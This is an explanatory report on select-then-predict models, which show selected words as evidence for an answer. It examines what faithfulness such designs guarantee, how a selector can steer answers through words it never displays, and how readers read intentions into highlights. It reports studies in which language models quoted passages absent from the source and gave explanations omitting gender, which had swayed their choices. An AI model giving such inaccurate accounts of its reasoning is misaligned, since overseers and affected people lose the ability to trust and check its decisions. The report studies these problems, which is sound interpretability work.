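# Selected evidence and the reasons readers infer from it in AI systems

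## How systems select evidence before they answer

Some AI systems answer a question about a text in two stages. One component reads the whole text and picks out a few words or sentences. A second component receives only that selection and gives the answer. The user sees the same selection beside the answer, as its explanation. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, have built such systems since 2016, mostly to sort documents, for example film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or news stories by topic.

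Selecting evidence before answering limits what information can reach the component that answers. Readers may also infer that the words shown on the screen are the reason for the answer. How much these two claims differ depends on how the system selects evidence and produces answers, so the report describes those steps first.

### The selector and the predictor

A system might have to label this twelve-word hotel review positive or negative: "Booked by my employer. The room was clean, the lift was broken." It displays only the word "clean" and answers "positive".

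This arrangement goes by the name select-then-predict. The component that reads the review and chooses "clean" is the selector, and the component that turns "clean" into "positive" is the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the whole system as one formula:

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

Here x is the input text, a sequence of words. The selector is m_s, and its output m_s(x) is the mask, which papers often call h: a list of zeros and ones, as long as the text, with a one for every selected word. For the hotel review the mask is 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0, because "clean" is the eighth word. The sign ⊙ means multiplication item by item, so a word times one stays and a word times zero disappears. Words can be multiplied because a neural network represents each one as a row of numbers. In the version that *Learn from A Rationalist*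 (Dai and Goebel, 2026) describes, an unselected word becomes a row of zeros. The predictor, m_p, takes what remains, and m(x) is its answer. The selector receives "employer" and "broken" as input, but the predictor does not.

The design goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which tested it on beer reviews. One reviewer had given a beer five stars for its look, and the system had to predict that rating and select the phrase behind it, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Lei and colleagues called the selected words a rationale, and much of the literature still does. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against the word because it suggests a human intent behind the selection that the system may not have. "Displayed evidence" is a more neutral name for the selected text as the user sees it.

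The formula can be applied to data other than language. Dai and Goebel also use the design on photographs, which they cut into 196 square patches. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) applies a selector and a predictor to genetic measurements from breast cancer patients.

### Learning what to select, and keeping it short

Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. The training data of Lei and colleagues held reviews and star ratings, with no marks on the words that mattered. They trained the two components together to keep down a single cost, made of the predictor's error plus a penalty on the selection:

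penalty = λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The designer sets the two weights, λ. The first term favours short selections, and the second favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. During training, the selector gives each word a probability of being selected. The program then draws a few selections at random, computes the loss for each, and shifts the probabilities towards the selections with lower loss.

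In the hotel review, selecting "clean" alone means one word and two switches, one into the selection and one out of it. Selecting both "clean" and "broken" means two words and three switches, since the review ends on "broken". Adding "broken" therefore raises the penalty by λ₁ + λ₂, and is worthwhile only if it lowers the prediction error by more than that.

Without a penalty for length, the selector could pass on the entire review with no loss of accuracy, and the user would get the whole review as the explanation. Lei and colleagues required a selection to be "short and sufficient", meaning short enough for a person to take in and sufficient to reach nearly the same answer as the full text. They tested sufficiency through the predictor's error, but assumed that a short selection is understandable.

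Shorter selections reduce accuracy, and designers decide how much accuracy to give up. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) kept 10 percent of the words in biomedical abstracts and 30 percent in film reviews, close to the share that human annotators had marked in the same collections. Dai and Goebel penalize selections that are longer or shorter than a target share, which they generally set at 10 percent for film reviews. Ten percent of the twelve-word hotel review is about one word. With a similar target, "clean" would appear alone partly because the designer had left room for only one word, and the reader couldn't learn this from the screen.

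Training the selector and predictor together is awkward. Dai and Goebel call it a "chicken and egg" problem because the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words help, and the predictor needs sensible selections to learn the task. Jain and colleagues avoid this with FRESH, which trains the parts one after the other. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it only to score how important each word appears to be. A simple rule then keeps the top-scoring words or the top-scoring stretch of text. (A separate selector can also learn to imitate those choices.) Finally, a new classifier, the predictor, learns the task from the kept snippets alone.

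Training the predictor before the selector also works. Ellinson and colleagues describe an earlier system, REAL-x, whose makers trained the predictor on inputs with random parts blanked out, then trained a selector for it. But such a predictor has to handle every possible selection. Twelve words allow 4,096 different selections, and each additional word doubles the number.

Selection-inference applies the same separation to multi-step reasoning. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, built it from large language models. A selection step reads a question and a list of statements and picks a few of the statements. An inference step then receives only those statements, without the question, and writes one new statement that should follow from them. The new statement joins the list and the cycle repeats; the last inference serves as the answer. For example, when asked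 what Emily is afraid of, the system selects "emily is a wolf" and the statement that wolves are afraid of mice, then infers that Emily is afraid of mice. Later that year Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, added a component that decides when to stop, aiming to give users a chain of steps they could check themselves.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

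Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two should be kept apart because an explanation can have either one without the other.

Suppose an ordinary classifier reads a whole hotel review and labels it "positive" because of the word "employer", since its training data included many positive reviews by business travellers. A second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, then outputs "the room was clean". That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because it doesn't show what led to the label. Displaying "employer" would be more faithful, but it would look absurd to a reader.

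The confusion matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached the prediction. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the process, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with nicer-looking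 highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decides.

In an early test by Lei and colleagues on the appearance of beers, 96 percent of the words their selector chose were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. The figure was 81 percent for a rival method based on attention weights (numbers inside a network that govern how strongly it draws on each word). The selector's score is good evidence of plausibility, meaning agreement with human readers, but any case for the design's faithfulness has to rest on its structure.

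Here, faithfulness always concerns how an answer was produced. In work on systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer, "faithful" often means instead that the answer agrees with the documents. For example, Signé (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, forces a model's quotations to match the retrieved text word for word. A quotation can match the text exactly and still have played no part in producing the answer.

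### Why designers called these systems faithful by construction

The phrase comes from Jain and colleagues, who argue that the snippet can be presented as a faithful explanation of what the predictor did, however complicated the predictor is, because the predictor had no other text available. This holds even if the importance scores that guided the selection were inaccurate, since they affect only which words the predictor receives. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this advantage "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction.

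Jain and colleagues contrasted their approach with heatmaps, which colour the words of a text by how much weight a model seems to give them. In a modern language network, the numbers that represent "clean" at an inner layer may also carry information from "broken" and every other word in the review. A bright patch over "clean" can therefore reflect an unknown mixture of words. Removing "broken" before the predictor starts prevents its information from reaching the prediction through "clean".

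Popular tools that compute an explanation after the answer have a related weakness. LIME makes small changes to the input, measures how the answer changes and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP estimates each word's average contribution across many combinations of words. Dai and Goebel object that neither ensures faithfulness, because the features it marks as important may not be the ones the model relied on.

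The same complaint applies to explanations that language models write for their own answers. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) asked two models to predict from the plans of 250 clinical trials whether each trial would run to completion, and to quote up to five passages as evidence. Shen then deleted the quoted passages and asked again. One of the models, deepseek-v4-flash, gave exactly the same probability as before for 37 percent of the plans. This may be partly because a long plan can make the same point twice, but deleting the quoted passages changed this model's predictions only 1.4 times as much as deleting random ones. Across this task and a second one, Shen could not find 16 to 19 percent of the quotations in the plans. A mask cannot invent a quotation in this way, because it can only mark words that are already in the text.

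An explanation can also leave out a factor that affected the answer. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, reproduce an example in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. When the experimenters swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age, but never gave gender as a reason.

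Luo and colleagues' remedy resembles select-then-predict. A helper model lists the pieces of information in the question and deletes those that the main model did not credit in its first explanation. The main model then answers the shortened question without seeing the original, so its own explanation in effect selects the evidence. The method may therefore change the answer to fit the explanation, rather than correct the explanation. On questions with a planted hint, it raised the correlation between how much each piece of information influenced the answer and how often the explanation credited it from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model. Luo and colleagues had chosen those questions because the hint had changed the model's answer, so the initial correlation was unusually low. The method also relies on the helper to delete the right information.

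*Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, by Jacovi and Goldberg, describes several ways people can use the displayed words if the predictor really worked from them. The hotel guest could dispute the label by pointing to an omission, "you ignored the lift", or by accepting the evidence and contesting the step from "clean" to "positive". A developer could sort errors into cases where the system selected the wrong words and cases where it drew the wrong answer from the right ones. Someone with no opinion of the hotel might trust the answer more if the system displayed "clean", which is a sensible basis for it, than if it displayed a comma.

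In their other paper, Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that any design is transparent. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation too, until several groups tested them and began to doubt this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim, and that it should be tested for faithfulness in the same way as explanations computed after the fact.

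## What the design guarantees about the flow of information

In a select-then-predict system, changing the unselected text cannot change the answer if the selection stays the same. This exclusion guarantee holds whatever the two components learned in training.

To state it exactly, take two texts of the same length, x and x′. Suppose the selector chooses the same mask h for both, and the texts agree on every word that h selects. Then h ⊙ x and h ⊙ x′ are identical, so

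m(x) = m_p(h ⊙ x) = m_p(h ⊙ x′) = m(x′)

The proof relies only on the predictor giving the same output for the same input, or the same probabilities if it involves chance. If someone changes "lift" to "shower" in the hotel review "Booked by my employer. The room was clean, the lift was broken", and the selector still picks only "clean", the answer is still "positive".

The guarantee depends on removing the unselected words completely. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) tested one system that multiplies each word by a weight between 0 and 1. A word with a weight of 0.02 still reaches the predictor, so the paper counted every word with a weight above zero as selected. The guarantee also covers only the text that passes through the mask. In the question-answering task that Jain and colleagues used, the system selected words from a passage, but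 the predictor could also read the whole question.

### Where the usual wording goes too far

Many papers make a stronger claim. Liu and colleagues cite *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) for "certification of exclusion", the claim that unselected input has "no contribution to prediction". *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) repeats the claim almost word for word. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) go further in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, writing that the design ensures the selected words "were responsible for the classification". Jain and colleagues more carefully limited their claim to the prediction "made by pred", their name for the predictor.

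Yu and colleagues were comparing selection with attention weights, where a word with a low weight can still have a large effect on the answer. A word that the mask sets to zero cannot affect the predictor, so their claim is true of the predictor. But it is false of the whole system, as the hotel review shows.

Suppose the selector passes on "clean" if the review contains the word "employer", and "broken" otherwise. The predictor turns "clean" into "positive" and "broken" into "negative". For the original review, the system displays "clean" and answers "positive". If the review instead said "Booked by my sister. The room was clean, the lift was broken," the selector would find no "employer" and pass on "broken", and the predictor would answer "negative". Changing "employer" to "sister" reverses the answer, although neither word appears as evidence.

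| Change to the review | What happens to the mask | Word the predictor receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Selector chooses it | clean | positive |
| "lift" becomes "shower" | Selector chooses it again | clean | positive |
| "employer" becomes "sister" | Selector chooses it again | broken | negative |
| "employer" becomes "sister" | Experimenter keeps the old mask | clean | positive |

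The exclusion guarantee applies when an experimenter keeps the old mask. But in normal use the selector runs, and the word "employer" determines the answer.

Training can favour a rule like this, though nobody would write one on purpose. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied tasks in which one feature determines which other features matter. In one example, the input is eleven numbers. If the eleventh is zero or more, the correct answer depends on the first eight; if it is negative, the answer depends on the fourth to the tenth. The selector can pass on whichever group applies, and the predictor can tell from the group which calculation to make. The eleventh number matters every time, but the selector never needs to pass it on. They proved that when the two components train together under a penalty on the length of the selection, the best solution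 leaves such features out, because including them adds to the penalty without improving accuracy.

In a medical example, a patient has chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the patient's risk of death. The system could then display the scan as its evidence without ever showing the blood test that led it to choose the scan.

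A stronger kind of explanation would rule this out. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train networks to output a "minimal sufficient reason", the smallest set of input features that keeps the prediction unchanged as long as those features stay the same. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) gives a version with probabilities. Let f be the whole model, x the original input and S the set of features in the explanation. Keep those features as they are and draw the rest at random to make a new input, z. The explanation is sufficient if

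Pr[f(z) gives the same answer as f(x)] ≥ δ

where δ is a threshold such as 0.95. For the hotel review, suppose the random draw changes only the fourth word and puts "employer" there half the time. Keeping "clean" fixed then preserves the answer only half the time, so "clean" is not a sufficient explanation at that threshold. "Clean" and "employer" together are sufficient, because the selector will always pass on "clean".

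Lei and colleagues required a weaker form of sufficiency, which concerns only how well the predictor does with the selected words. The word "clean" could meet that requirement even if the word "employer" controlled the answer.

### How much information can get through

Information theory gives another way to state the guarantee, as a limit on quantity. Let X be the text, Z what the predictor receives, and Ŷ the answer. The chain

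X → Z → Ŷ

means that the text can affect the answer only through Z. It follows that

I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures in bits how uncertain Z is before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first inequality means that the answer cannot carry more information about the text than the predictor's input does. The second means that this input cannot carry more information about the text than it contains in total.

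Suppose half of all hotel reviews contain the word "employer". Under the rule above, Z is then "clean" half the time and "broken" half the time, so it carries one bit of information. The answer carries that whole bit, so all three quantities equal one and the inequalities hold. They hold even though the bit records whether "employer" occurs in the review, because they limit how much information gets through without restricting which words it is about.

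The limit is also very loose. Besides the selected words, the predictor may have access to the positions the selector chose, and the number of possible choices is enormous. The table gives the number of possible masks for several kinds of selection. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of that count, the most information that the choice of mask alone could carry.

| What the selector may choose | Possible masks | Bits |
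|---|---|---|
| 1 word of 12 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 2 sentences of 20 | 190 | 7.6 |
| 10 words of 100, in one unbroken stretch | 91 | 6.5 |
| 10 words of 100, anywhere | about 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 |
| 15 words of 150, anywhere | about 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 67 |

A yes-or-no answer needs one bit. The choice of two sentences out of twenty can encode seven such answers, even without counting the content of the sentences. Liu and colleagues' systems select about a tenth of the words in hotel reviews that average 144 to 155 words, which is roughly 15 words out of 150.

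Keeping selections short therefore doesn't prevent the mask from carrying the answer, and in trained systems Jacovi and Goldberg could predict the answer from the mask alone more often than chance. Requiring one unbroken stretch of text limits the mask far more, reducing its capacity from 44 bits to 6.5 when ten words are selected from a hundred, but that is still more than enough for a yes-or-no answer.

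### When the predictor can see positions

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the predictor can determine where the selected words appeared in the text. Whether this is true depends on how the designer removes the other words.

If unselected words become zeros, every word keeps its slot. The predictor receives the hotel review as twelve slots with "clean" in the eighth, so its input reveals the whole mask. Jethani and colleagues describe a variant that puts a special marker in each unselected slot, which reveals the positions just as clearly. A designer can instead give the predictor the selected words as a separate short text, as Jain and colleagues do. If that text carries no position numbers, the predictor receives only the words, their order and how many there are.

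The word "was" occurs twice in the hotel review, as the seventh word and as the eleventh. If the predictor can see positions, a selector could signal "positive" by passing on the seventh word and "negative" by passing on the eleventh, although the evidence would be "was" both times. A predictor that receives only the snippet "was" cannot tell the two apart. Hiding positions does not prevent the "employer" rule, though, because the predictor can tell "clean" from "broken" without knowing where they occur.

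Visible positions also narrow the guarantee to edits that keep the text the same length and leave the selected words where they were. Changing "employer" to "old boss" makes the review one word longer and moves "clean" from the eighth slot to the ninth. This changes the predictor's input, so its answer may change even if the selector still picks "clean". Chen, He and colleagues (2022) note in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* that added text can disrupt the predictor in this way even when the selector leaves all of it out.

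### What the guarantee leaves open

The predictor may not have used everything it received. The film reviews that Jain and colleagues studied average 728 words, and their predictor received more than 200 words of a typical review. The guarantee would be the same if the predictor had relied on only five of those words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot shorten the selection once the selector has made it.

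The answer also does not have to depend on the displayed words. Suppose a predictor answers "positive" unless it receives "broken". If "clean" is the only word it receives, it answers "positive", but it would give the same answer to an empty selection.

The exclusion guarantee doesn't cover how the predictor uses a word. In the hotel example, a predictor that answered "positive" to words with an odd number of letters would give the same answers as one that had learned what the words mean, because "clean" has five letters and "broken" has six. The guarantee would hold for both. Jain and colleagues concede that they don't clearly understand how their predictor uses the text it receives.

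They also concede that their method cannot readily show why the system selected one piece of text over another. The choice may sometimes be an accident of training. Yu and colleagues describe a text with two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the selector happens to start by choosing the second sentence and the predictor learns to work from it, the loss in their example is 2. The loss would be 1 if both components used the first sentence, but switching only the selector raises it to 10, and switching only the predictor raises it to 20. Training can therefore leave both components with the worse sentence, a problem Yu and colleagues call interlocking. The user would see that sentence as the evidence, with no sign that a better one was available.

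Small changes in wording can also alter the selection. Zheng and colleagues trained two systems on sentences from film reviews, then replaced single words with others of similar meaning, such as "writer" with "author". They kept only the replacements that left the system's answer unchanged. The selection still changed in 34 percent of cases for one system and 23 percent for the other. In the first system, more than 70 percent of the changes involved words other than the one replaced. The displayed evidence can therefore depend on details that few readers would think relevant. These cases cannot show an unselected word reversing an answer, because Zheng and colleagues excluded replacements that changed it.

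### What an auditor gains

The exclusion guarantee is still useful because unselected text can affect the answer only by changing what the predictor receives, and an auditor can check for such changes.

Suppose an auditor suspects that the hotel system favours business travellers. The auditor can replace "employer" with "sister", "friend" or "cousin" and run only the selector. If the predictor's input stays the same, its answer must too, and the auditor doesn't need to run or understand the predictor. Otherwise, the auditor can run the predictor to see whether the answer changes. Under the rule described earlier, a single replacement would expose the problem. The test requires access to the selector, which someone looking at one review and one highlighted word doesn't have.

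The design also makes it easier to keep records. If the operator stores the exact input to the predictor, an auditor can later reproduce the answer without the rest of the document. Jain and colleagues give the use of gender as an example of what people cannot detect without faithful explanations. If the stored input did not mention gender, that would show that the predictor had not read a direct mention of it. The auditor would still have to test whether gender had affected which words were selected, and whether those words hinted at it.

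A selector can also protect the answer from misleading text if it leaves that text out. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant sentences to reviews. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable review of a beer's appearance. The accuracy of a classifier that read the full text fell from 93.8 to 59.5 percent, while the accuracy of one select-then-predict system fell only from 95.4 to 89.7 percent.

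On hotel reviews, however, where the task was to judge cleanliness, the two select-then-predict systems lost more than the full-text classifier did, 35 and 43 percentage points compared with 20. Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the selector. When they added a sentence such as "My car is dirty", one system selected "dirty" or its opposite, "clean", 98.5 percent of the time. The version of that system trained on beer reviews had selected the adjective in the added sentences about tea only 20.5 percent of the time. The guarantee held in both tasks, but it does not protect the prediction from text that the selector passes on.

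Some designers choose to give up the guarantee. Brinner and Zarrieß list several faults of select-then-predict systems, including selectors that determine the answer themselves and lower accuracy than ordinary classifiers. They instead propose a single model that reads the full text, classifies it and scores each word's importance in the same pass. The highlighted words then cannot determine the answer. But every word reaches the part of the model that gives the answer, so the faithfulness of the highlights has to be tested.

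### Wording a caption

A caption beside the evidence could be limited to what the design supports. The two captions below show the difference for a system that displays "clean" and answers "positive".

| Supported by the design | Overstated |
|---|---|
| "The component that gave this answer received only the highlighted word and its position. Another component read the whole review and chose that word. Other words may have affected the choice." | "This review is positive because the room was clean. The rest of the review had no effect on the answer." |

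The supported caption uses "received" because nobody has shown that the predictor used the word, or used it for its meaning. The caption also mentions the component that read the whole review, since "employer" could have affected the answer through that component. The designer can leave out "and its position" if the predictor receives a snippet without positions, and should mention the question if the predictor also receives it.

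The overstated caption implies that "clean" caused the answer and that the predictor interpreted it as praise for the room. Its second sentence is false under the "employer" rule. If the screen has space for only a few words, "Text given to the classifier" is safer than "Reason for this answer".

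## What readers add when they call the evidence the reason

The caption "Reason for this answer" above the word "clean" can mean that the word caused the answer, that it is good grounds for the answer, or that the system treated it as counting in the answer's favour, as a person might. Philosophers of action distinguish these senses. The exclusion guarantee covers only part of the causal sense.

### Three senses of "the reason"

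The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason by the questions they answer. A normative reason favours doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which a person acts. An explanatory reason explains why the person acted. The three differ in the case of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is that he believes in it. He has no normative reason to kill her, since she was faithful and infidelity would not justify murder anyway.

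The entry is about actions, but it says an account of reasons should arguably cover beliefs and feelings too. Applying the distinction to a label such as "positive" therefore extends it only slightly.

In the causal sense, the reason for an answer is the events that led to it. A reason in this sense doesn't require a mind, since rust can be the reason a bridge fell. The exclusion guarantee concerns reasons of this kind because it rules out one kind of cause, an unselected word that reaches the predictor directly. It doesn't establish whether "employer" led to the choice of "clean", or whether "clean" affected the answer once it reached the predictor.

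Whether "clean" justifies the answer depends on the review and on what "positive" means, and hardly at all on how the system works. A program that chose its label at random and then picked a pleasant adjective from the review could display the same word, and the word would support the label just as well. Normative reasons also have to be weighed against each other. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the embarrassment it will cause is a reason not to. In the hotel review, the clean room counts towards "positive" and the broken lift counts against it, but a predictor that received only "clean" could not weigh the two. If anything, the exclusion guarantee weakens the justification, because it means the predictor had no access to the contrary evidence.

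The motivating sense has the strictest requirements. On most accounts, the agent must at least believe the consideration, and on an influential but disputed view, the agent must also regard it as a good reason. By that standard, calling "clean" the system's reason means that the system in some way registered that the room was clean and treated this as speaking for "positive". Knowing which words the predictor received isn't enough to establish this. The predictor that answered "positive" to any word with an odd number of letters would give that answer for "clean" without registering anything about the room.

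### From causes to intentions

Jacovi and Goldberg use two terms from social psychology to describe the step from cause to motive. Causal attribution is an account of which events led to a behaviour, while social attribution is an account of the aims or intentions behind it, as in their example "she drank the water because she was thirsty". They take both terms from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another.

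People attribute intentions to things that plainly have none. The classic demonstration is Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), in which 34 students watched a film of about two and a half minutes and wrote down what happened. In the film, two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even that student called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people, and 19 of them told a connected story. In one typical account, two men fought over a woman.

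Another 44 students saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner the disc had come to kill; in another, the triangles were parents arguing over a child. Questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" encouraged the students to describe the shapes as people. So viewers may agree that there is an intention but disagree about what it is.

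Jacovi and Goldberg write that the same thing "clearly" happens when people try to understand a model's predictions. Heider and Simmel's film is weaker support for this than it looks, because its shapes chased and struck each other, whereas a highlighted word doesn't move. Miller partly fills this gap. Following the psychologists de Graaf and Malle, Miller argues that people give artificial agents human traits and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Miller also reports that people rarely expect a complete cause. They pick one or two causes out of many and treat those as the explanation. Because a single displayed word looks like an explanation of this kind, a reader could easily take "clean" for the cause that mattered most.

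Readers can attribute quite specific intentions to a system. Jacovi and Goldberg note that if a translation program always gives "doctor" a masculine form, a user may think it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs. A user who sees highlighted text may suppose that the system summarized the document before making a decision, or that it was defending a decision it had already made.

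Jacovi and Goldberg define an interpretation as having aligned faithfulness if it accurately describes what caused the decision and the system also behaves as it would if it had the intentions readers attribute to it. Designers control the causal chain but not how readers interpret it, so Jacovi and Goldberg want designers to work out readers' expectations first, which will differ with the task and the use, and then build a system that meets them. They suggest writing these expectations as constraints on what each component may do. For example, if readers think the selector is summarizing, it must not choose words to suit an answer it has already reached.

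### Components that do not do what their names suggest

A causal description of a neural module network can be correct and still mislead. The network answers a question by running a small program made of trained components, each named for its job. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a pair of images, it counts the output of a component called find[dogs], counts what is left after filter[black], and compares the two numbers. The computer does run this program, so the program looks like a faithful explanation.

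In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the network's components worked as intended. In one example, the network correctly answered that not all the dogs were black, but find[dogs] had missed a dog because it was already doing part of the filtering. Experts had marked the right output for every component in 536 examples. With the most flexible counting component, the network answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, against 71.7 percent for a model with no such structure. However, its components' outputs scored only 0.11 for agreement with the experts on a scale from 0 to 1, where the highest achievable score was 0.89.

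Training had rewarded only the final answer. Since the counting component could use the image's visual features, it could do the finding and filtering itself, and training did little to make the earlier components find the right dogs. Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with a counter that had no access to those features, pretrained "find" and "filter" on their own tasks, and kept information about other words in the sentence out of each component. The score rose to 0.47, and accuracy fell to 68.7 percent.

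Subramanian and colleagues called the original network unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue instead that the program describes the computation correctly, but the names lead people to expect something else. On their account, renaming "find" as "component 1" would be an easy partial remedy, because it would remove the false expectation without changing the computation. The names "selector" and "predictor" carry the same risk, since someone who learns them will naturally suppose that the selector doesn't predict.

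### Eight claims about displayed text

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone might attach to a highlight. They group claims 1 to 6 into two kinds of behaviour, and claim 3 belongs to both.

| | Claim about the displayed text | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It supports the decision. | | yes |
| 2 | The system selected it after deciding. | | yes |
| 3 | It is sufficient for making the decision. | yes | yes |
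| 4 | The system selected it without regard to the decision. | yes | |
| 5 | The system selected it before deciding. | yes | |
| 6 | It includes all the information that informed the decision. | yes | |
| 7 | The pattern of selected words is enough for the predictor to decide. | | |
| 8 | It explains nothing. | | |

Readers who treat the selected text as a summary assume that it was chosen before the decision, as when a clerk condenses a file for a judge without knowing what the judge will have to decide. Readers who treat it as evidence assume that it was chosen afterwards, like the passages a judge cites to support a ruling. These readings conflict because the same text can't have been selected both before and after the same decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think readers are unlikely to believe claims 7 and 8, which describe ways a system can fail.

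All of this is an argument about what readers might think. Jacovi and Goldberg ran experiments on models but did not show people highlights and ask what they took them to mean. The list is also probably incomplete. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) relay other reasons people mark text: it is easy to forget, it is unclear and needs another look, or it contradicts what they believe. None of these fits neatly under "summary" or "evidence".

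### Why the design guarantees none of claims 1 to 6

The argument has a simple structure once its steps are set apart:

1. As designed, the system selects text first and decides afterwards.
2. Claims 1 and 2 describe text chosen to back a decision that already exists. They do not fit a system that works as designed.
3. Designers do not control what the selector computes internally. If it learned from the same task as the predictor, it may reach an answer of its own before it selects.
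4. In that case the real order is predict, select, predict. The selection depends on the hidden answer, and the final answer depends on the selection.
5. Claims 3 to 6 describe text that the system chose with no answer in mind and that carries what the decision needs. A hidden answer undermines them.
6. A guarantee must hold whatever the components have learned, so select-then-predict guarantees none of the six.

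The conclusion concerns only what is guaranteed, so a particular trained system might well satisfy several of the claims. The argument depends mostly on step 3. Jacovi and Goldberg allow that a selector built purely to summarize, with no access to the task, could in theory fit the summary reading. They say that this is hard to achieve and that no model at the time did it.

Step 2 works better for claim 2 than for claim 1. If "reason" means justification, "clean" can be a reason for "positive" whether the system picked the word before or after deciding. But the design doesn't guarantee justification either, because a selector can pick "was", which supports nothing. So claim 1 fails as a guarantee, but for a different reason from the one in step 2.

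Claim 3 is the hardest test of the argument because the design does guarantee it if "sufficient" means only that the predictor needs no other words from the text. Every select-then-predict system produces its answer by running the predictor on the selected text, so in this sense claim 3 is true of all of them, including one that displays the word "was".

Readers who call "clean" sufficient for "positive" usually mean that somebody who understood the word could reach the answer from it, and perhaps that the predictor did so too. Jacovi and Goldberg seem to have something similar in mind when they describe a summary as holding enough information for informed decisions in a different context. Under this reading, claim 3 implies that replacing "clean" with "spotless" in the predictor's input should leave the answer unchanged, or nearly so. The design does not rule out predictors that fail this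 test, such as the letter-counting one, which would answer "negative" because "spotless" has eight letters.

Even here, step 5 doesn't quite follow. A selector might choose "positive" because of the word "employer" and then pass along "clean", which a sensible reader would accept as enough for "positive". In that case the hidden answer doesn't make claim 3 false, but it removes the guarantee that claim 3 is true, which is enough for an argument about guarantees.

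Claims 5 and 6 have the same double meaning, because "the decision" can be the predictor's or the whole system's. The predictor always answers after the selection and learns about this particular text only through it, so both claims always hold for the predictor's decision and fail only for the whole system's. Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion is right about what readers are likely to mean, but too strong if "the decision" refers only to the predictor's.

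### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

The difference between the readings matters in each of Jacovi and Goldberg's three uses: disputing a decision, debugging a model and taking advice from one.

Suppose a guest wants to dispute the label "positive". If "clean" is a summary, everything left out played no part, so the guest can complain that the system ignored the lift, and the hotel can reply that the system also ignored who had booked the room. If "clean" is evidence for a decision based on the whole review, its appearing alone doesn't show that the system ignored the lift. The guest can still dispute whether a clean room is enough to make the review positive. The design doesn't support the hotel's reply, but it does support a narrower complaint, that the component that answered never received the word "lift" and so could not use it.

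Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point with a long, mixed review of a book holder. They imagine two systems that both classify the review as "positive". One displays only the word "nice", and the other displays enough passages to serve as a summary. If someone claims that the product's sturdiness was unimportant to the decision, readers can't check that claim from the single word. The longer selection appears to make the claim safer, but only if the selector was summarizing the review.

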